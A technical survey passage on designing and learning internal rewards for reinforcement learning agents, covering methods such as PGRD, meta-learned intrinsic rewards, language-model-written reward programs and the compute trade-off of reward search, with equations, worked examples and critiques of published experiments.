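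In the cave, what the agent senses in one place changes its beliefs about others. A breeze makes pits more likely in several cells at once, and the variance bonus reflects this. A count-based bonus rewards any action the agent has rarely tried, even if the agent can learn nothing from it. With a large weight on the 1/√n bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. The best weight for both count-based bonuses was therefore tiny, and those agents behaved almost as if they had no bonus.

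The best weight for the variance bonus in the cave was 0.24. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would give a weight of more than 100 million. An agent with such a large bonus would seek almost nothing except information and would soon die in a cave full of pits.

The weights in the proofs are so large because the proofs assume the worst case at every stage. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, including ones far stranger than an agent's beliefs usually follow. They then allow for an error in every state and action at every round of planning, and assume that each error hides as much value as possible. Real problems seldom combine all of these worst cases.

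So the theory is more useful for choosing the form of a bonus than its size. Sorg treats the bonus's weight as another setting for the reward search to tune. The theorem no longer guarantees optimism for the tuned bonus, so the evidence for it is again its score.

These theorems also assume that the agent has enough computing power to solve its average model exactly, though it may ignore its own future learning. A chess program can't solve its model exactly even when it knows all the rules. If a planner ignores its future learning and also can't solve its model exactly, the proofs for exploration bonuses don't apply, and a bonus that would help an exact planner may mislead it.

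## How can an agent learn its internal reward?

In the early experiments, testing a candidate reward usually meant running an agent with it for a whole lifetime. Singh and colleagues' search for a reward for their hungry and thirsty animal took 243 million steps, although each candidate consisted of only four numbers. A grid over ten features with ten possible weights each would contain ten billion candidates. But a designer can use an agent's experience with one reward to improve that reward, and may then need far fewer trials.

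Many methods for learning an internal reward use gradients. They estimate how a small change to each parameter of the reward function would affect the objective return, then move all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it.

### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which adjusts a planning agent's reward during a single lifetime. The internal reward is a weighted sum of features:

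R(i, o, a) = β₁φ₁(i, o, a) + β₂φ₂(i, o, a) + …

Here o is the current observation, a is an action, and i is a record that the agent keeps, such as when it last visited each place. PGRD learns the weights β. At every step, the agent first plans to depth d with its model T:

Q₀(o, a) = R(i, o, a)

Q_d(o, a) = R(i, o, a) + γ Σ_{o′} T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

At depth 0, it considers only the reward for its next action. It then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher values:

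μ(a) = e^{τQ_d(o, a)} / Σ_b e^{τQ_d(o, b)}

This rule is called softmax, and a larger τ makes the best action more likely. The randomness is necessary because if the agent always took the best action, most small changes to the weights would not alter its behaviour, and the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

Next, the agent works out how each weight affected the plan. If b* is the best action after o′, then:

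∇Q₀(o, a) = φ(i, o, a)

∇Q_d(o, a) = φ(i, o, a) + γ Σ_{o′} T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

This recursion has the same form as planning, with features in place of rewards. The result is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The effect of the weights on the choice of action is:

∇ ln μ(a) = τ [∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b μ(b) ∇Q_d(o, b)]

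An entry is positive if the chosen action leads to more of that feature than the agent's average action does.

Objective reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, so the agent keeps a fading sum of these gradients, called an eligibility trace. It updates the trace z after each action, and then updates the weights using the objective reward r_O that it has just received:

z ← κz + ∇ ln μ(a)

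β ← β + α(r_O z − λβ)

κ sets how slowly the trace fades, α is the learning rate, and λ pulls the weights toward zero so that they stay bounded.

Take the line of four cells again, with a depth-0 planner, τ = 1 and κ = 0.9. The reward has a weight of 1 on food and a weight β, initially zero, on the number of the cell entered. Moving right contributes 0.5 to β's trace from cell 0, 1 from cell 1 and 0.54 from cell 2. If the agent walks straight to the food, the trace ends at:

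0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.54 ≈ 1.84

The food is worth 1, so β rises by 1.84α, ignoring the pull toward zero. If the agent steps back from cell 1 to cell 0 once on the way, the trace ends at 1.44 and the food arrives two steps later. Either way, β becomes positive and the agent starts to favour moving right. The update counts only food as a reward, not the bonus.

At planning depth 0, the internal reward is a score for each action, and PGRD reduces to an older policy-gradient algorithm, OLPOMDP. Sorg and colleagues therefore describe a reward function as one way of specifying a policy, and planning as what converts that reward into behaviour.

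### What convergence does and doesn't secure

PGRD comes with a convergence theorem, which extends a result by Bartlett and Baxter about OLPOMDP. It makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, actions and observations, the planner's model is fixed, and the gradient of the reward is bounded.
- For every setting of the weights, the environment and the agent's record together have a single stationary distribution, so the long-run return does not depend on where the agent starts.
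- The algorithm never reaches weights at which the policy has no gradient. Such points can occur where two plans tie, but they make up a set of measure zero.
- κ is at least 0 and less than 1, λ is positive, and the learning rates satisfy Σα_t = ∞ and Σα_t² < ∞, as α_t = 1/t does.

Then, with probability 1, the weights converge to the set of stable equilibrium points of:

dβ/dt = g_κ(β) − λβ

g_κ is an approximation to the gradient of U that improves as κ approaches 1. With κ close to 1 and λ small, an equilibrium is typically near a local peak of U.

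A gradient method does not guarantee U(R) ≥ U(R_O), even when R_O is a candidate, because it can stop at a reward where no small change increases U. Suppose the reward has one weight, β, and U has a peak of 0.30 at β = −1 and another of 0.40 at β = 1, where the internal reward equals R_O. A search that starts at β = −0.5 climbs to the lower peak and stays there.

Starting at R_O avoids that particular trap, but the agent can still end up worse off. Suppose U(β) = 0.40 − 0.1(β − 1)², so that R_O, at β = 1, is the best candidate. With λ = 0.05 and an exact gradient, the equilibrium satisfies:

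−0.2(β − 1) = 0.05β

The solution is β = 0.8, where U is 0.396. The pull toward zero has made the agent slightly worse than it was at the start. Errors in the approximate gradient can also make the agent worse, as can chance, because each update depends on a small sample of experience. Scoring R_O as well and keeping whichever reward scores higher still guards against this.

### Learning in the worm world

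Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD in the world with three corridors and a visible worm. The agent began with R_O as its internal reward, and they compared it with the same agent without reward learning. They used two sets of candidate rewards, both of which contained R_O. One set had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action. The other had only four kinds of feature: the objective reward, a constant, inverse recency for places, and inverse recency for actions.

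In lifetimes of 5,000 steps, learning the reward improved the return at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6 the planner could always reach the food, so learning the reward could not improve the return. With the full table of weights, agents of all depths approached the best possible return. With the smaller set, agents of depth 3 to 5 approached it sooner, but shallower ones levelled off below it. A small candidate set can speed up learning but lower the best return an agent can reach.

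In another experiment, the agent's model left out the walls between corridors. Starting from R_O then led to such poor exploration that the agent started from small random weights instead. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents of every depth eventually behaved optimally. The depth-0 agent learned fastest because it ignores the model.

The theorem doesn't exactly cover these runs, because the learning rate was constant, λ was zero, and in some tests the agent learned its model along the way. Sorg and colleagues also tried many values of α and κ for each agent and reported the best, and the comparison doesn't count the runs used to find those values.

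### A gradient through the learner

PGRD works for planners, whose reward affects behaviour directly, but a learning agent's reward affects its behaviour only by changing what it learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) accounts for this indirect effect by differentiating through the learning step.

Write w for the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The internal reward is R = R_O + cB, where B is a bonus computed by a second network with weights β, and c sets the size of the bonus. The policy follows the internal reward:

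w′ = w + α G_R ∇_w ln π_w(a | s)

G_R is the discounted internal reward that follows action a. The bonus network then follows the objective return of the updated policy:

β′ = β + α′ (∂U/∂w′)(∂w′/∂β)

The last factor measures how the bonus changed the policy's update, and the factor before it measures whether that change was good for the designer. The method estimates both factors from the same episode to use less experience, reweighting each action by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy.

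For example, suppose an agent chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^{−w}) and B otherwise, where w is its only policy parameter. At w = 0, both actions are equally likely. The agent tries A, with α = 0.1 and c = 1. Raising the bonus for A by 1 would raise w′ by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the objective reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, U rises by about 0.25 for each unit of w, so the gradient of U with respect to the bonus is about 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the bonus increases. If B were the better action, the gradient would be negative and the bonus for A would decrease.

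Each candidate reward is R_O plus a bonus the network can represent, and a bonus of zero gives R_O. Zheng and colleagues compared their agent with one trained on R_O alone in 15 Atari games, over 50 million steps per run. Their agent did better in all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on a human-normalised scale in 9 of them. However, they tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and plotted the best, while the other agent kept its default settings. Part of the advantage may therefore come from tuning.

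A second comparison used no task-specific tuning. The agent had to learn to move five simulated bodies, and it received its accumulated objective reward once every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved performance with four of the bodies but worsened it with the four-legged Ant. With Ant, the learned reward did worse than R_O even though the set contained R_O.

Zheng and colleagues also removed R_O from the internal reward and trained the policies on the bonus alone. The results were similar for three of the bodies, worse for one and better for another. The set of internal rewards the agent could learn no longer contained R_O, because the lumps depended on up to 20 earlier steps and the bonus network took only the current step as input.

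The method considers only how a reward affects the next update, and it changes the reward while the agent is still learning from it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of changing rewards and describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### Learning across many lifetimes

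A reward that helps an agent explore may take several episodes to improve its objective return. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a reward network to maximise that return over an agent's entire lifetime. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a new task, and only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next. The network's input is the agent's whole history, including the objective rewards received, so it can encourage the agent to visit a place and stop once the agent has been there.

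The gradient has the same two parts as before:

∇_β U = E[G_life ∇_w ln π_w(a | s) ∇_β w]

G_life is the objective return over the rest of the lifetime. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the method tracks the reward's effect through only a limited number of them. A second network estimates the objective return after that.

One of the test worlds contains three objects whose values are fixed within a lifetime but differ between lifetimes. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. The agent has to collect the objects in different episodes to find out which is best. Always choosing C gives an average of 0.25 per episode, while knowing the values of A and C and picking the better one gives about 0.40. Trying A once instead of C loses 0.25 on average, because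 A's average value is zero, but the information adds about 0.15 to every later episode. A reward trained to maximise the return of a single episode would discourage trying A, even though the average gain exceeds this loss within two more episodes.

The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first two episodes and then return to the better one. It discouraged them from ever visiting B. In another version, where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the reward started to penalise the agent's current favourite a few episodes before each swap, which made the policy more random and easier to change.

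A third world required a key to open any box and had more than 3 billion states. Agents trained on R_O never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward performed almost as well as the best exploration strategy that Zheng and colleagues could design by hand. R_O was one of the network's inputs, so the candidate set included R_O to the extent that the network could represent it. But only the agents with the learned reward benefited from many earlier lifetimes. The comparison shows that a reward can store useful knowledge, but it leaves out the training needed to acquire that knowledge.

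A designer with many lifetimes to learn from could instead train a policy to adapt quickly. RL², which does this, did better than the learned reward in the original worlds because its policies could already navigate. When the experimenters swapped the effects of the left and right actions, and of up and down, the transferred policies did badly, but the learned reward still worked. It also helped agents that had four extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, though it had been trained with a different learning method. The reward network had learned which places were worth reaching, which did not depend on how an agent got there.

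### Implicit differentiation

Methods that follow only one or a few updates can misestimate a reward's eventual effect. Suppose learning settles where two policy parameters satisfy β − 2w₁ = 0 and β − 0.02w₂ = 0. Raising β by 1 eventually raises w₁ by 0.5 and w₂ by 50. After one update with a learning rate of 0.01, however, both have risen by 0.01. A gradient based on that update would not reflect the hundredfold difference in the eventual effects.

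Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoided this by differentiating the end point of learning. Let Δ(w, β) be the learner's average update. At the end point w*, this update is zero, and it must still be zero after β changes and the learner settles again. Therefore:

∂Δ/∂β + (∂Δ/∂w)(dw*/dβ) = 0

dw*/dβ = −(∂Δ/∂w)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂β)

Multiplying the second line by ∂U/∂w* gives the gradient for the reward. In the example, the formula gives 1/2 and 1/0.02, the correct long-run effects. This method doesn't require storing the updates that led to w*, whereas differentiating through each update takes more memory the longer the agent learns.

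The difficulty is the matrix ∂Δ/∂w, which would have a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters. Gupta and colleagues approximate its effect without writing it out, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They also assume that learning converges, but many practical learners converge only approximately.

Their method, BARFI, starts from R_O and a designer's hint, h, such as a bonus for imitating a known strategy. It learns a blend:

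R(s, a) = f(s, a) + g(s)R_O(s, a) + k(s)h(s, a)

The set contains R_O, with f = k = 0 and g = 1. BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor and subtracts a penalty proportional to it, to favour rewards that give useful feedback quickly. This penalty can override the basic guarantee. Suppose R_O achieves an objective return of 0.90 but requires a discount factor of 0.99, while another reward achieves 0.88 with a factor of 0.5. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 times the factor leaves 0.801 for R_O and 0.830 for the other reward, so even a perfect search would choose the reward with the lower objective return.

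Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad hints on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill.

| Use of the hint | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blend (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to R_O | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used for shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

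BARFI lost a little performance when the hint for the pole was good and avoided a large loss when it was bad. The shaping results look strange because the hints depended on actions, so the theorem about potentials did not apply. An agent that earns a hint of 1 for the right action at two successive steps receives γ − 1 from the shaping, a small penalty for doing well. These comparisons test how to use a hint, not how much BARFI gains over training on R_O alone.

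Gupta and colleagues also show that a learned reward can compensate for a flaw in the learning algorithm. Common policy-gradient methods omit the factor γᵗ that the exact gradient requires, but a suitable reward and discount factor can reproduce the exact update. Potential-based shaping can't correct this flaw because it leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. It can also make individual updates noisier.

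More recent work has reduced the computation needed for such gradients. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses entropy regularization, which gives the optimal policy a known formula and so removes the need for the matrix of second derivatives.

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, consider a designer who can change an agent's environment but doesn't know its reward. The candidates here are environments, so the question of including R_O doesn't arise. The designer has to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, which determines it only up to potential-based shaping. The shaping doesn't affect the agent's optimal policy in the current environment, but it biases the designer's estimate of how the agent would respond to a change. Kusaka and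 colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the bias cancels if the designer combines observations from sufficiently varied environments.

### The learner as a black box

A designer can also train the source of rewards without differentiating through the learner. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats this source as a second reinforcement learning agent. The second agent's action at each step is a number, which the first agent receives as its reward. The second agent learns by trial and error which numbers lead to good lifetimes for the first. It needs no information about how the first agent learns, so the same method works with almost any learner. However, its training signal can be noisier than a gradient through the learner.

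Pappalardo and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that had only 4,000 steps to learn each task. They trained the reward network on 50 versions of a task and tested it on 50 others, with different positions for the goal or the object. The network received a sparse success signal, R_O here, as input, so it could in principle output that signal unchanged. Agents trained directly on R_O made little or no progress. Agents trained on the learned rewards succeeded more often than agents trained on either R_O or a detailed handwritten reward in all three kinds of task, which were reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button.

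Pappalardo and colleagues also used the handwritten reward to score lifetimes when training the learned one. The second agent therefore maximised something related to R_O but different from it, and the basic guarantee would not cover even its best possible result. In a harder test, they trained the network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others. The network still improved the new agents, but their success rates were much lower than on the kinds of task used in training.

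*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) describes a way to use several internal rewards without choosing between them. The designer supplies the rewards, which need not include R_O, and each one trains its own exploratory policy. The gradients of those policies with respect to R_O then update a separate base policy. The internal rewards can differ greatly from the designer's goal because they are used only to find places where objective reward is available.

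### Rewards written by language models

Gradient methods adjust the numbers in a reward whose form the designer has already chosen. A language model can also propose the form by writing the reward as a short program. In Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, GPT-4 writes several reward programs, an agent trains on each, and GPT-4 uses the results to write new versions. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments. The search takes a lot of compute because every proposal requires a full training run.

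*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets up the search as an optimal reward problem. The agent trains on a reward program, and the system chooses among programs using a separate task score that the agent never sees. In each round, a language model writes 16 programs. Some prompts ask for unusual ideas, others for cautious repairs to the best program so far, and others for a combination of two good programs. The system keeps the five best programs from all rounds. Eureka builds only on the latest round, so it can lose a good reward if the next batch is worse.

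Chang and colleagues compared these rewards with a sparse signal for completing the task, the closest thing in their experiments to training on R_O. The match is inexact because some scores measure more than completion. For example, Ant's score is its forward speed. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Completion signal only | Written by experts | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
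| Anymal, a four-legged robot | −1.962 | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
| Quadcopter | −0.345 | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.021 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |

All the detailed rewards did far better than the completion signal. The differences between them are harder to judge. On a scale where the completion signal scores 0 and the experts' reward scores 1, R2E averaged 2.49, but most of that comes from the cabinet, where the experts' reward worked badly and R2E scored 8.1. Without the cabinet, R2E averaged about 1.4.

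In principle, the candidate set is every reward program the language model could write, but the search covers only the programs it does write, and nothing ensures that R_O is one of them. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of proposals and explores the promising branches further, shows the model only the part of the environment's code that describes observations. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, starts from a simplified version of an existing reward, which is a sensible starting point but not necessarily R_O. A designer can add R_O by hand, but it would rarely be selected because the completion signal did so badly in these tasks.

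The length of the trial runs may matter more. In *MLREF* (2026), which covers 17 robot tasks, agents train for 3,000 rounds while the search chooses a reward, and then for 20,000 rounds with the chosen one. Sorg's fishing agent needed different rewards for short and long lifetimes, so the best reward after 3,000 rounds may not be the best after 20,000. Short trials save a lot of computation, but they can favour rewards that produce early progress.

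A language model can also rewrite the agent's control program without using a reward, as in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*. Each revision needs one trial instead of a full training run, so this method is faster and uses less compute. However, its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

### Discovered learning rules

An internal reward changes one input to a fixed learning rule, but some researchers search for the rule itself. Pappalardo and colleagues moved toward this by replacing their learned reward with a learned advantage, a direct judgement of how good each action was. A reward also gives credit to the actions that came before it, whereas an advantage applies to only one action. The learned advantage did slightly better than the learned reward, though the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the training tasks in the ten-task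 test.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* went further and learned both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. DiscoRL (Oh et al., 2025) scaled up this approach. A neural network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's policy and future predictions. Some of the predictions have no predefined meaning. Many agents use the same network to learn in different environments, and a gradient computed through their learning adjusts the network so that later agents earn more objective reward.

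The candidates are therefore learning rules, and all of them take the objective reward as an input. The set includes the conventional rule only to the extent that the network can approximate it, and the search starts from a random rule. Oh and colleagues first trained a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. This rule matches or surpasses human-designed learning objectives on Atari, the Procgen games and the survival game Crafter, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026). Agents in both groups learn from the same objective reward, so the gain comes from using that reward better. The result does not show that a different reward would have helped.

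The search for a rule can also use a language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses an evolutionary method, originally for writing reward programs, to write programs for the learning rule.

Training Disco103 took 103 games designed by people. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) instead trained a rule on 16 randomly generated environments, but it is still unclear whether longer training would make the rule competitive. A discovered rule may also depend on its training conditions, as internal rewards do. Disco103 was trained in environments that stay the same while the agent learns, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* examines what happens when the agent has a teammate that is also learning.

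## When is the search worth its computing cost?

A reward that improves an agent may still not be worth finding, because the search takes computing time that the designer could have used to let the agent plan further ahead. Bratman and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier experiments, most of which did not count the search's computing time against the agent. Those experiments demonstrated "weak mitigation", meaning that a better reward exists. Bratman and colleagues defined a stricter test, "strong mitigation", in which the search and the agent share one computing budget.

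### One budget for both

Let θ stand for the settings that determine how much computing an agent needs, such as its planning depth. Res(θ) is the computing that the agent uses with those settings, and τ is the most that the designer can afford. The conventional design pursues R_O with the best affordable settings:

U_conv(τ) = max U(θ), over all θ with Res(θ) ≤ τ

The alternative adds a component C that searches for a better reward while the agent runs. Its computing counts against the same limit:

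U_nested(τ) = max U(C, θ), over all θ with Res(C, θ) ≤ τ

Strong mitigation holds for a given τ if U_nested(τ) > U_conv(τ).

Suppose a chess program has one second per move. With R_O alone, it can search four moves deep and wins 60 percent of its games. If it also learns a bonus for capturing the queen, it has time to search only two moves deep and wins 55 percent. The bonus improves the two-move search, which would win only 40 percent without it, but the program wins more often if it skips the bonus and searches deeper. If the program could learn the bonus quickly enough to search three moves deep, it might win 62 percent, and learning the bonus would be worth the computing time.

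Under the definition, bad trials also lower U(C, θ), because an agent behaves badly while it tests a poor reward and so loses objective reward.

### A critic and an actor

Bratman and colleagues split the agent into a critic and an actor. The critic receives the objective reward, R_O, and chooses an internal reward from the candidate set. The actor plans or learns with that internal reward and chooses the actions. The critic can change the actor's reward at any step. The critic's own goal is R_O, so it has a confounded reward.

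The critic has to explore, choosing between the candidate reward that has worked best so far and another that might be better. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines by playing them. Unlike a slot machine's payout, though, a reward's result depends on what was tried before, because the previous reward affects where the actor starts. Early results can also mislead, since a reward that sends the actor on a long trip to food earns nothing until the actor arrives. And if the actor is still learning, the same candidate may score differently later.

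The critic can reduce these problems by keeping each reward for a while before judging it, but it doesn't know how long is enough. In 2007, Talvitie and Singh, in *An Experts Algorithm for Transfer Learning*, had proposed a method for a similar problem, in which an agent must choose among policies adapted from earlier tasks. Their algorithm, AtEase, works in rounds:

1. It tries every candidate for the same number of steps, however badly some of them do.
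2. It ranks the candidates by their average return and runs the best one for several more periods of that length.
3. If the return in any period falls well below the candidate's earlier average, it drops that candidate and moves to the next.
4. It starts a new round with longer trials.

Talvitie and Singh used a two-state world to illustrate the need for long trials. One policy earns 0.5 per step almost immediately. The other earns 1 per step once it reaches the rewarding state, but from the other state it has only a one in ten chance per step of getting there. Two standard bandit methods switched policies too often to discover the second policy's value. A simplified AtEase quickly found the second policy and returned to it in every later round. On an ordinary bandit problem, where a single step gives a fair sample of an option's value, AtEase did worse than those methods because it kept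 giving bad options longer trials.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem about AtEase depends on the time a candidate needs to show its long-run value. Write U(s, t) for a candidate's expected average return over t steps from state s, and U for its long-run average. Its ε-mixing time is the smallest T such that, for every t ≥ T and every starting state s:

|U(s, t) − U| ≤ ε

Bratman and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes a finite candidate set, a finite mixing time for every candidate, and an actor and critic that together fit within the computing limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the nested agent's average objective return then comes within ε of U(R*), the return of the best candidate. The number of steps required is polynomial in R*'s mixing time, 1/ε, 1/δ and the other problem parameters. They derive the result from a theorem that Talvitie and Singh stated without proof, citing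 its similarity to an earlier result by de Farias and Megiddo.

A finite set excludes rewards with continuously adjustable weights unless the designer restricts the weights to a grid. Even a small grid can require a lot of computation. Trying each of 125 candidates for 100 steps takes 12,500 steps.

Assuming finite mixing times rules out mistakes that the agent can't undo. If one candidate makes a robot fall down the stairs and break, the others can't earn their usual returns afterwards. Talvitie and Singh also assume bounded rewards and fixed policies, so their theorem doesn't directly cover an actor that never stops learning.

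A finite mixing time can still be too long. In the fishing world, the agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so any shorter trial would have made a reward for fishing look bad. The theorem guarantees good performance eventually, but possibly not within the agent's lifetime.

The theorem also does not prove strong mitigation. It compares the nested agent with the same actor given the best candidate from the start. If R_O is in the set, this means that the nested agent does nearly as well as that actor would with R_O, or better. But a conventional agent has no critic to pay for, so it may be able to afford better settings, θ′. Strong mitigation follows only if:

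U(R*, θ) − ε > U(R_O, θ′) for every θ′ with Res(θ′) ≤ τ

Whether this holds depends on how much the critic costs and how much better the actor performs with the new reward.

### Foraging under a time limit

Bratman and colleagues tested strong mitigation by limiting the processor time per decision. Their smallest world is a 5×3 version of the bird's three corridors, with a meal worth 1 in place of the worm. Each corridor also ends in a food source that never runs out and gives an objective reward of 0.01. A planner that can't look far enough ahead to find the meal may choose one of these sources instead.

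Each candidate reward added at most three terms to R_O: a bonus for places the agent had not visited recently, a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, and a term for the distance to the meal. The AtEase critic chose among 125 combinations of weights, including R_O alone. Another critic used PGRD, which adjusts the weights continuously.

With a planning depth of 5, every nested agent collected more objective reward over 20,000 steps than the conventional agent. When the agents had equal computing time per decision, the nested agents did better below about 0.22 milliseconds and the conventional agent did better above it. At depth 11, the conventional agent already behaved optimally, so a critic could only add computing time without increasing reward.

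Part of the nested agents' advantage may come from the distance term, which gives the actor its distance to the meal. The conventional agent did not have this information. A designer could also have used the distance to score the positions at the end of each plan, without searching over rewards.

The AtEase runs did not match the theorem's assumptions exactly. Bratman and colleagues set ε to infinity when the critic was using its preferred candidate, so the critic never dropped a candidate for doing worse than expected.

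They then used larger worlds and UCT, which searches by simulating many possible futures. The candidate rewards for these worlds replaced the distance term with a measure of the model's errors. In one world, dark rooms like the one in the bird experiments separated the corridors, so the agent's model was wrong in those rooms. They also tested a taxi task, described below.

| Task | Planner's model | When the nested agent did better |
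|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging world | Correct, given in advance | Below about 8 ms per decision |
| Larger foraging world | Learned | At every setting tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Wrong, given in advance | Below about 2 ms, with the PGRD critic |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Wrong, learned | At every setting tested |
| Taxi | Given in advance | Below about 4 ms, with a Q-learning critic |
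| Taxi | Learned | The nested agents did poorly |

When the planner had a model from the start, the critic was worthwhile only under a tight limit. This pattern is more informative than the exact times, which depend on the computers of 2012.

In the foraging worlds, the critic's rewards also helped the actor learn its model faster by encouraging it to keep exploring. The conventional agent explored only by acting at random 10 percent of the time. A fixed exploration bonus might have provided some of the same benefit without a critic, but Bratman and colleagues did not test one.

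### The taxi task

In the taxi task, the agent must collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. It earns 1 for a correct delivery, loses 0.5 for a wrong one, and loses 0.05 on every other step. The critic had 36 candidate rewards: one for each of 25 taxi positions, one for each of five passenger positions, one for each of five weights on the bonus for less recently visited states, and R_O.

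The AtEase critic did poorly because it looked for one reward to use in every state. A reward for being at the pickup point, for example, helps only until the taxi has the passenger. The theorem guarantees a return close to that of the best single candidate, but no single candidate helped much here. A critic that used Q-learning could choose a different reward in each state, and it learned to set a series of subgoals, each of which the actor could reach with little planning.

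This critic failed when the actor had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest it may have failed because the actor's responses change as its model changes, which puts the critic's old estimates out of date. With a fixed model, the actor always responds the same way to a given reward in a given state, so the critic faces a standard Markov decision process. The foraging critics coped with learned models, so a changing actor doesn't always make the search fail.

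### Othello

In the largest test, Bratman and colleagues used Othello on 6×6 and standard 8×8 boards. The objective reward was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The nested agent used a PGRD critic and a UCT actor, and played against a conventional UCT opponent with fixed settings. The researchers tried 20 combinations of search depth and number of simulations, and ran 12 trials of 30,000 games for each agent.

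Because of the critic, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per decision as the conventional agent when both searched to a depth of 25 with 500 simulations. But the learned reward improved the search so much that the nested agent could use fewer and shorter simulations and still win more often at equal time per decision.

Sorg says that the computation PGRD needs at each step is proportional to the planner's own, which can make it small compared with that of deeper search. If a planner checks every sequence of moves and has five actions to choose from, a critic that doubles the work adds less computation than one more step of lookahead, which multiplies the work by about five. But if the planner can reuse stored values in a small world, an extra step may take very little computation.

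The Othello result has two qualifications. First, the candidate rewards were weighted counts of the pieces on the board, with no separate term for winning, so none of them equaled R_O and the basic guarantee did not apply. Second, the nested agent learned from one game to the next, while the conventional agent started each search afresh. An agent that used R_O and spent the extra time learning to evaluate positions better might have improved too.

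The agent also had a long time to learn. A full game on the standard board takes about 30 moves per player, so the agent makes about 900,000 decisions in 30,000 games. At 0.1 seconds each, that is 25 hours of play. The same critic would probably not help much in a program that played only ten games.

### Spreading the cost

A search that is too expensive for one agent may still be worthwhile if many agents use the result, as Bratman and colleagues note. Let S be the computing time of the search, and suppose that the new reward lets a planner reach the same performance in c₁ seconds per decision instead of c₀. The search pays for itself after

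N = S / (c₀ − c₁)

decisions. If the search takes 10 hours and cuts the time per decision from 15 to 5 milliseconds, N is 36,000 / 0.01, or 3.6 million. A popular game program would reach that number quickly. A robot that makes one decision per second would need about 42 days.

Evolution can spread the effort of the search over even more lives. The search for the hungry and thirsty animal's reward took thousands of simulated lifetimes, far too many for one animal, but a species could use the result for generations.

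The calculation assumes that the reward keeps working. If an upgraded planner needs a new reward, as in the line of four cells, S should also include the computation used to find it.

### Recent searches and their budgets

Reward searches that use language models usually train a new policy for each candidate reward. *RF-Agent* acknowledges the computation this requires as a limitation of both its own method and Eureka. Researchers have started to compare searches under the same computing budget, but they often give the agent trained on R_O much less computation.

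*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reduced computation by not fully training a policy for every candidate reward. It trains a separate policy for each candidate in short stages, and after each stage it selects which one to train next. Because the policies are separate, training on a bad reward can't set back the others, as it can in Bratman and colleagues' design. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved 56 percent more task reward than a search that trained each candidate in full. It also matched the performance of expert-written rewards while using up to eight times fewer processors.

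Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the return that their system loses by training inferior candidates. They assume that the best candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other's after any equal amount of training. This assumption excludes a reward that starts slowly and overtakes the others later, like the fishing reward.

ORSO's comparison between searches is fair, but its comparison of the searches with the task reward R_O is not, because the searches had 5, 10 or 15 times as much training as the agent that used R_O alone.

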